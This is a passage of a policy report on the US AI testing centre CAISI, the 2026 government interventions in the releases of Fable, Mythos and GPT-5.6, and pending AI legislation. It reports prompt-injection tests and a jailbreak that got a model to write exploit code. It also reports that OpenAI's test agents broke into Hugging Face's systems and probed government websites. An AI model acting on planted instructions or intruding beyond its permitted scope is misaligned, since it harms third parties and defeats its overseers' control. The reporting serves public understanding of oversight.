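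CAISI needs help from other agencies when a test involves secrets, because it is assigned to lead unclassified evaluations. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to organise this work. The institute chaired the taskforce, which included specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. For instance, CAISI's testers might find that a model gives detailed answers about a dangerous chemical but be unable to tell whether those answers would help someone make a weapon. A specialist with a security clearance could check them against secret data.

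NIST still expects CAISI to develop and run evaluations with most of these departments and with the intelligence agencies. But NIST's current description of the centre does not mention TRAINS, so it is unclear how much of the work still goes through the taskforce. The NSA's classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 are separate. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

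Finally, CAISI reports what it found. The developer can use the report to fix weaknesses before release, and other agencies can use it to prepare for the model's capabilities. The public has little evidence of how often this works. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to Britain's AI Security Institute but none to CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but if so, outsiders can't check whether the companies fixed them.

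The total number of evaluations is also uncertain. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports more than forty by June 2026. The article, which has no named author, calls the forty a public record, but NIST's news pages list only a handful, so the figure probably includes many that CAISI never published.

### What the DeepSeek tests found

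CAISI's best-known public work is on Chinese models, especially those of DeepSeek, a developer that lets anyone download its models' weights. CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May 2026. In a letter to the White House, Senator Ted Budd credits this research with exposing "significant security vulnerabilities" and argues that it helps businesses avoid unsafe models (Budd (2026)).

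V4 Pro also appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which describes the tests in detail. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI downloaded both Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers. To check that it had set up GLM-5.2 properly, it repeated two of Z.ai's own tests and got matching results.

The table gives some of the scores, rounded to the nearest per cent.

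| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking a web browser component | not tested | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 32 (estimate) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 44 | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 74 | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
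| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |

ExploitBench tests AI models on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its own choosing. Mythos Preview earned 57 per cent of the available points, nearly three times GLM-5.2's share.

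The two software tests show why a government might want tests of its own. SWE-bench Verified is public, so a model may have seen the problems or their solutions during training, whereas CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 16 points behind Mythos Preview on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. The tests measure different skills, so having seen the problems before may not explain the whole difference. Still, Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it was well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

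To compare models over time, CAISI combines results from many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance, a model with that lead would succeed about 91 per cent of the time. On this measure, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with an American model released six months earlier. For cyber tasks alone, the gap was about four months.

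CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack the models when they worked as agents. It put malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other downloadable models but not as long as the American models.

The tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it didn't refuse any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a real attack with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

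These results have several limits. DeepSeek's score on the hacking puzzles is an estimate from a sample of the tasks, and its lead over GLM-5.2 on PortBench is within the margin of error. GPQA no longer separates strong models well, since all five scored between 90 and 96 per cent. Small changes in method can also change scores. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower on the mathematics tests without a set of instructions that its developer supplied.

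A more basic limit of the biology test is that CAISI measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A model that confidently gave useless advice could look more dangerous than one that gave a short, accurate answer. Because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, the refusal tests show only the minimum that a determined user could get from it.

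### The halt to published assessments

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

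Officials have a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a report that explains which attack works best against a particular model could help an attacker. But the assessment of GLM-5.2 shows that CAISI can publish scores without publishing the attacks. Companies and foreign governments can also often run the public tests themselves.

Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He accepted that the NSA should help evaluate leading models, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and companies improve their tests.

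The halt was not complete, as NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. That month it also published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with Britain of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna's letter quotes the assessment's finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. But ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, so publication had probably slowed or ended again after the summer.

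Both July assessments evaluated Chinese models. The one on GLM-5.2 included scores for American models, but only for comparison. If this pattern holds, the public will learn about the weaknesses of foreign models from CAISI but will have to rely mainly on American developers for information about their own models.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions or censor their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna complained that CAISI's recent reports on Chinese models no longer covered this, and the GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on censorship.

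### Guidance for developers and agencies

CAISI also writes guidance with other parts of NIST. In autumn 2026 it worked with the NSA and CISA to publish ten recommended practices for dealing with incidents during the training and testing of AI models. The practices cover agents that act without instructions and get round the limits their operators set. Under these practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

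Like all of CAISI's guidance, these practices are voluntary, but other agencies can give them more force by writing them into contracts or regulations. CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to help evaluate models that federal agencies are considering buying.

### What CAISI lacks

Without a statute, CAISI has little protection from a later Commerce Secretary, who could close it by announcement or leave it open and assign its staff to other work.

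CAISI also has no right to access developers' models. So far the largest American developers have been fairly cooperative, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in June 2026. But a company has the least reason to cooperate when it expects a bad result, which is when the government most needs to test the model.

CAISI cannot block the release of a model or compel a company to fix a problem. Transformer points out that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to act on its findings. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. CAISI had apparently tested one of them only days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

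The ABC News report compares CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. CAISI does the equivalent of the crash tests, but it publishes only some of the results, and its standards are voluntary.

### The bills to put CAISI into law

The main bill to write CAISI into statute is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the bill, and it has support from both parties. He has argued that it is "unhealthy" for every new administration to set up "a brand-new agency", and that regulators in fields such as medicine or finance need a lasting source of expertise on evaluating models.

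The bill would mostly write CAISI's current work into law. That work includes managing voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating their models and giving them feedback, testing foreign models, and coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. The bill would also rename CAISI again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in late June 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal year 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. That is twice the $10 million Congress appropriated for 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year for CAISI to receive it.

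Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. He told the committee that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the amount to endanger the bill. Its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that House rules were also an obstacle, because they prevent a new bill from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is $20 million for CAISI.

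The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit but withdrew that one too, because the right number was unclear. He may return to both questions if the bill reaches the House floor.

Another provision orders a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, either to a different Commerce office or into a separate agency within the department. The study would also consider whether CAISI should have more money and legal authority. The bill leaves these most disputed questions for later, which probably helped it win unanimous support.

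The administration seems broadly favourable. Early in 2026 Kratsios told Congress that codifying CAISI was an important part of the President's AI agenda, but he wanted CAISI to focus on standards, which he considers NIST's strength. By July he was also calling its model testing important work that needed more resources.

The bill has not become law, and committee approval is the furthest it is known to have got. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Obernolte will have to reintroduce it.

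The Senate has a broader bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn, introduced it on 26 February 2026. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but went no further. MeriTalk reports that the 2026 bill would establish CAISI in law and expand the government's authority to hire AI specialists. It would also require NIST to set up teams that attack and defend AI systems in exercises, and to develop standards for detecting AI-generated content.

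Much of the Senate bill has little to do with testing frontier models. It would fund prize competitions, have science agencies release at least 20 datasets for AI research, create a coalition with allied countries on standards, and order a review of federal regulations that may hold back innovation. These provisions give more senators a reason to support the bill, but also more to disagree about. The House bill is narrower, so it may be easier to pass.

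Neither bill appears to give CAISI the power to demand a model or block its release. The House bill would mainly preserve the existing arrangement, and Cantwell describes the standards in hers as voluntary. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for a future secretary to close it, but would not by itself stop the White House from replacing the director after four days.

### CAISI on the seven tasks

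The scores below are judgements about CAISI as of December 2026. "Strong" means CAISI can do most of the task with its present staff and authority, "partial" means it can do some of it, and "weak" means it contributes very little.

| Task | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Know what is being built | Weak | It learns about unreleased American models only when developers choose to tell it. |
| Test | Strong for unclassified work, partial overall | It has skilled testers and its own private tests, but needs companies' consent and other agencies' secret data. |
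| Set standards | Partial | It publishes useful guidance that no company has to follow. |
| Decide on release or restriction | None | It can't restrict a model, and officials who can do so need not consult it. |
| Respond to incidents | Weak | It has helped write guidance for developers but has no authority to take charge of an incident. |
| Share information | Partial | It works with security agencies and with Britain, but the White House has limited what it publishes. |
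| Answer to Congress, the courts and the public | Weak | Members of Congress can question it, but it has no general duty to publish or explain its findings. |

H.R. 9363 would change few of these scores. More money could improve the testing, and a statute would give CAISI clearer duties that Congress could hold it to. CAISI's scores for knowing what companies are building and for deciding on releases would stay the same, because both depend on powers the bill does not grant.

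## How did the government decide in the 2026 cases?

In summer 2026 the government intervened in the release of two companies' frontier models, and CAISI led neither decision. In June, senior officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about a day after Amazon warned them about Fable. Two weeks later, officials persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. A third case, which began in July, concerned the behaviour of AI agents inside a company, not the release of a model. Much of what is known about the first two cases comes from anonymous sources, who often had a reason to blame the other side.

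### The order against Fable and Mythos

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The government had seen Fable before the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

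Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using both models, so the company switched them off for everyone. The letter did not explain the security concern, and Anthropic said the government had so far described its evidence only verbally. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

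The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, and that all eight could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim.

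Katie Moussouris, an outside expert and the chief executive of Luta Security, agreed with the company after reading the report, which Anthropic had given her. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In her view, the researchers had asked the questions that people defending a system would normally ask.

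### The 24 hours before the letter

Most of the account of how officials reached the decision comes from unnamed sources. Axios reported that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had some reason not to damage the company. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite three officials who said Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns himself. But a person familiar with Amazon's side told them the administration had asked for the company's feedback.

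On Friday morning Treasury Secretary Bessent, National Cyber Director Cairncross, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. A White House official said they had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". About six senior officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that a narrow bypass was much less dangerous than one that removed all the safeguards, but he did not persuade Bessent and Cairncross.

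The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours on Friday asking the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. They also dispute whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat when officials first tried to reach him, a claim Anthropic calls "absolutely false".

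David Sacks, who had stepped back from his daily White House role and has repeatedly clashed with Anthropic, gave the administration's version under his own name. He said Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026).

Officials may also have been worried about China. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the June order to these concerns. Concern about China would be a better explanation than the jailbreak for why the order covered only foreign nationals.

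### Who assessed the risk, and under what law?

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has said more on the record than any other official. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI was responsible for that, according to S&P Global (2026).

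CAISI's testing probably did not lead to the order. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the later ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its own view of Fable, so Anthropic is the only source for what the researchers concluded. Transformer judges that CAISI was only peripherally involved. CAISI's director at the time, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials on the Monday after the order. Kessler may have meant only that CAISI is the office that normally assesses models.

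Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review took place. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter like the one Commerce sent to Anthropic. Before June, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains.

The legal basis was uncertain. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained it and did so on 16 June. In it, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a statutory power to place interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter still covered foreign nationals from every country and named no military use. The essay also questions whether using a model online counts as an export,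 because the user never sees the model's weights or code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was less sceptical. He called the authority plausible and the facts unclear, though he was writing the day before the letter became public. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

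### How Commerce lifted the controls

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of approved US organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. The restriction on Fable had lasted 18 days. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles, who had both attended the meeting before the order, pressed Commerce to reopen access.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). In a letter to the company seen by Reuters, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on releasing future ones and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

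Sexton's complaint about the government's silence is mostly fair. The government had called the model a threat, but it did not say whether a technical fix by Anthropic was what changed its mind. Anthropic did describe the fix publicly. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

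Most of the promises in Lutnick's letter concern Anthropic's future models and its relationship with the government, and have little to do with Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its models, its own staff to help with testing, and computing power. These are reasonable things for a government to want, and Anthropic says some of them continue earlier work. But it made the offers while, or just after, the government was blocking its main new product, and Loesel warns about this kind of bargaining.

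### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's case involved no legal order. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said it was doing so at the government's request. It had already shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

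It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing OpenAI's partners. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Bloomberg reported that officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the developer and the government choose partners together, which could describe either arrangement. But the agencies had not finished the order's testing framework, so OpenAI was following a process that they had not yet set out in writing.

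The request came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026), which cites an Axios report. The June order had given the heads of both offices only a consulting role. A source told Axios that Altman had discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 24 June, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. The same source said that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, Axios, 2026).

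OpenAI announced on 7 July that the public launch would be two days later. The claim that Commerce approved the launch after further government testing comes from one unnamed person cited by Axios, and Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* repeated it. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one.

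The official was right about the law, since Fable had needed a licence and GPT-5.6 had not. But it would have been risky for OpenAI to refuse, because it had just watched the government take a competitor's model off the market in a day. In July Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the order's process.

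The delay lasted 13 days. Transformer considers CAISI peripheral to this decision as well. The reports of government testing do not make clear which agency did the testing or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. On the day of the launch, OpenAI published its own assessment, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in which it rated all three versions of the model "High" for both cyber risk and biological and chemical risk.

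### The agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to disclose the intrusion publicly. It did so on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published in August. No general federal rule required OpenAI to report what its agents had done. Such a rule would not necessarily have brought a report much sooner, because a company can't report that it caused an incident until it realises that it did.

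Private organisations also produced the most detailed public investigations. OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August. None of them could compel another company to provide evidence, and the two research groups depended on OpenAI's cooperation to see what had happened inside its systems.

At a House hearing that week, FedScoop reported, Representative Obernolte said that the loss of control at OpenAI "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". His own bill, though, would give CAISI no power over a developer whose agents have escaped. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add requirements for containing models to the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that he wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

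Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI about seven weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the FTC inquiry had begun before OpenAI's disclosure, so it can't have started as a response, although the FTC could still use it to examine the intrusion.

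Inquiries like these can establish what went wrong and embarrass or penalise a company, but they are too slow to contain an agent that is still active. OpenAI itself decided to pause training of its latest models in September, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). The autumn guidance from CAISI, the NSA and CISA does not require companies to pause or notify anyone.

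### The cases and the seven tasks

The table sets the three cases against the seven tasks of a federal structure.

| Task | Fable and Mythos | GPT-5.6 | Agent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what is being built | Officials had worked with Anthropic before the release | OpenAI previewed the models | Depended on what the company noticed and disclosed |
| Test | Government testers took part, but an outside company's report prompted the order | Some further testing, by an unidentified agency | Company and private investigators did the published work |
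| Set standards | No agreed measure of a serious jailbreak | No published threshold | Voluntary guidance, published afterwards |
| Decide on release or restriction | About a day, by export-control letter | 13-day delay, by request | OpenAI paused its own training |
| Respond to incidents | Fast, but without a set procedure | Not tested | No agency had a clear duty to lead |
| Share information | Officials consulted the NSA, with no interagency review | Several offices involved | Relied on public and voluntary disclosure |
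| Answer for decisions | Private letter, then questions at a hearing | Officials denied having approved anything | Senate inquiry and congressional hearings |

The lack of a standard for rating jailbreaks did a lot of damage in the first case. Amodei and the officials disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and they had no scale that both sides accepted. Anthropic has since proposed one, with help from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things.

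A company shouldn't set the scale the government uses to judge that company's product. But even an imperfect scale would have turned the argument on 12 June into a question testers could answer, probably within a few days.

The first case also shows that some officials may have information that does not reach those making the decision. Anthropic had told officials several times about the planned release and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company. Sexton says that the officials whom Amazon alerted had not been involved in the earlier evaluations. An official who read Amazon's report without knowing about the earlier tests could easily see one successful bypass as proof that the safeguards had failed, while someone who knew about the tests might have seen it as the kind of narrow failure that the testers expected.

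It was also unclear who was in charge. Unnamed sources told Axios that Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough (*Inside the White House's AI power center*, 2026). A White House spokeswoman said the two were working closely together. Even if they were, companies had to deal with Treasury, Commerce and several White House offices, and could not know whose agreement would be final.

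### The defence of quick, informal decisions

Defenders of the administration think the system worked roughly as it should. Officials received a warning about a model they considered a national security threat, checked it with the NSA and acted within a day. Senior officials called export controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and paused access. Anthropic improved its safeguards, and the government lifted the controls in less than three weeks. OpenAI, which had been working with officials before its launch, lost only 13 days.

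Kessler told the House committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. A published rule takes months to write, and a new model may make it outdated. Even Sexton admits that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act.

The government needs to be able to act within a day when a release is dangerous, but much of the trouble in June had nothing to do with speed. Officials could have sent Anthropic the evidence with the letter, asked CAISI for a written opinion and published their reasons a week later without delaying the order by more than a few hours. The senior Democrat on the committee, Gregory Meeks, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. A Republican member, Keith Self, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

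Critics also say the administration treated Anthropic worse than its competitors because of earlier disputes between the company and the administration. Sexton asks whether a similar report about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would have led to a similar order. An administration official told Axios that other models had not passed the bar Mythos set, and officials did intervene when GPT-5.6 reportedly reached it. They were gentler with OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed to their request and had not yet released its model. With only two companies to compare, it is impossible to separate the effect of Anthropic's bad relationship with the White House from the effect of the timing.

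No attack followed the order against Fable, but nobody can say whether the order prevented one. The NSA may or may not have had classified reasons for concern that would make the decision look much better. Both release decisions came before the agencies finished the testing framework in August, so they provide little evidence of how well it works. All three cases were about hacking. If a model's most dangerous skill were in biology, officials would need different experts and could not test the danger by asking other models to repeat a piece of code.

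## What legal powers would the structure need?

When officials wanted Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, they used an export law because no statute gave them power over the model itself. Congress could write a statute that leaves testing voluntary, one that lets an official halt a model during training, or something in between. The main bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require disclosure and private audits and would allow emergency orders. It would not require the government to test models or companies to get permission before releasing them.

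### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks six powers by how far they let the government reach into a company's decisions.

| Power | What the agency may demand | What the company must do | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing, though it may ask for access | Only what it has agreed to do | No legal penalty |
| Required disclosure and incident reports | Risk plans, test results and prompt reports of serious incidents | Publish and report truthfully | Fines or a court order |
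| Required audits by licensed private verifiers | The verifier's reports and the evidence behind them | Hire a verifier, give it access and respond to its findings | Fines or a court order |
| Required government testing | The model itself, before release | Hand it over and give testers time to work | Fines, and in some proposals a ban on release |
| Licensing before release | Evidence that the model is safe enough | Wait for permission | Releasing the model is unlawful |
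| Emergency orders | An immediate halt, or limits on use | Comply first and argue afterwards | Much larger fines, and possibly prison |

CAISI's testing is currently voluntary, and H.R. 9363 would write that arrangement into law. Loesel and the White House favour voluntary testing, although the order against Fable has made it riskier for a company to refuse a test.

The power to require disclosure probably has the widest support. OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to build on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would publish their safety plans, report incidents, secure their model weights and protect whistleblowers. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already backed disclosure and outside audits, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared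 Committee this Summer* (2026).

The proposals may still differ in their details. OpenAI would require reports of incidents involving "deployed models", which might not have covered the agents it was testing when they broke into Hugging Face about six weeks later. The FRONTIER Act doesn't limit reporting to deployed models.

An audit lets someone outside a company check whether its disclosures are true. OpenAI accepts annual audits. The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would go further and require continuing assessment of the largest developers by an independent verification organization. Such an organization is a private body that the government licenses to audit how a developer handles severe risks.

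There are two quite different approaches to required government testing. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend fixes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is tougher. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, which could include a model's code, weights and training data. A developer that did not comply could not lawfully release its model and would face a fine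 of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and in the meantime the department would have to propose a permanent system.

To avoid the ban in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer must take part in the tests, but its model need not pass them. A developer that handed over everything could apparently still release a model with alarming results. Licensing would close that gap. Sexton, who writes for the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting that amounts to licensing, since a company could not release a model that failed. He would make each decision temporary and reversible where possible, and let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first. Either CAISI or a private verifier could do the vetting. Sexton says he does not want to give the government "a standing veto", because he thinks the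 White House already has one.

Emergency orders are the most far-reaching power, since they can stop a model that is already in use or still in training. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the FRONTIER Act includes them, and that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, also wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A company might still prefer emergency orders to licensing, because the government would have to act and justify itself, instead of the company having to wait for a licence and persuade the government to grant it.

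### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives received in July gives larger developers more duties. Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing a new model or substantially changing an old one. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of tests for catastrophic risk. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must send a full copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the new official who would run the system.

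Developers in the middle of the bill's three tiers, which starts at $1 billion in AI spending, must also write a risk plan called a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company recognises dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the weights and handles incidents. The company must publish the plan and follow it, and an outside auditor must check every year that it does. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these plans within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Without them, a company could comply fully by following a weak plan of its own.

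These developers must also report, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from models they use only in-house, and they must register with the Under Secretary before they develop or operate a frontier model. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds for rejecting a complete statement from a company that has paid its fee, so registration is not a licence.

Under the bill, a developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened. These incidents include theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, so it would have had until about 23 July to report, a week after Hugging Face's own disclosure.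 OpenAI's lawyers might have disputed whether the intrusion qualified, because the bill does not define "loss of control".

Developers in the top tier must also hire a licensed verifier. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Once licensed, the verifier can see the developer's unredacted records and systems and talk to its staff. It reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to soften it first.

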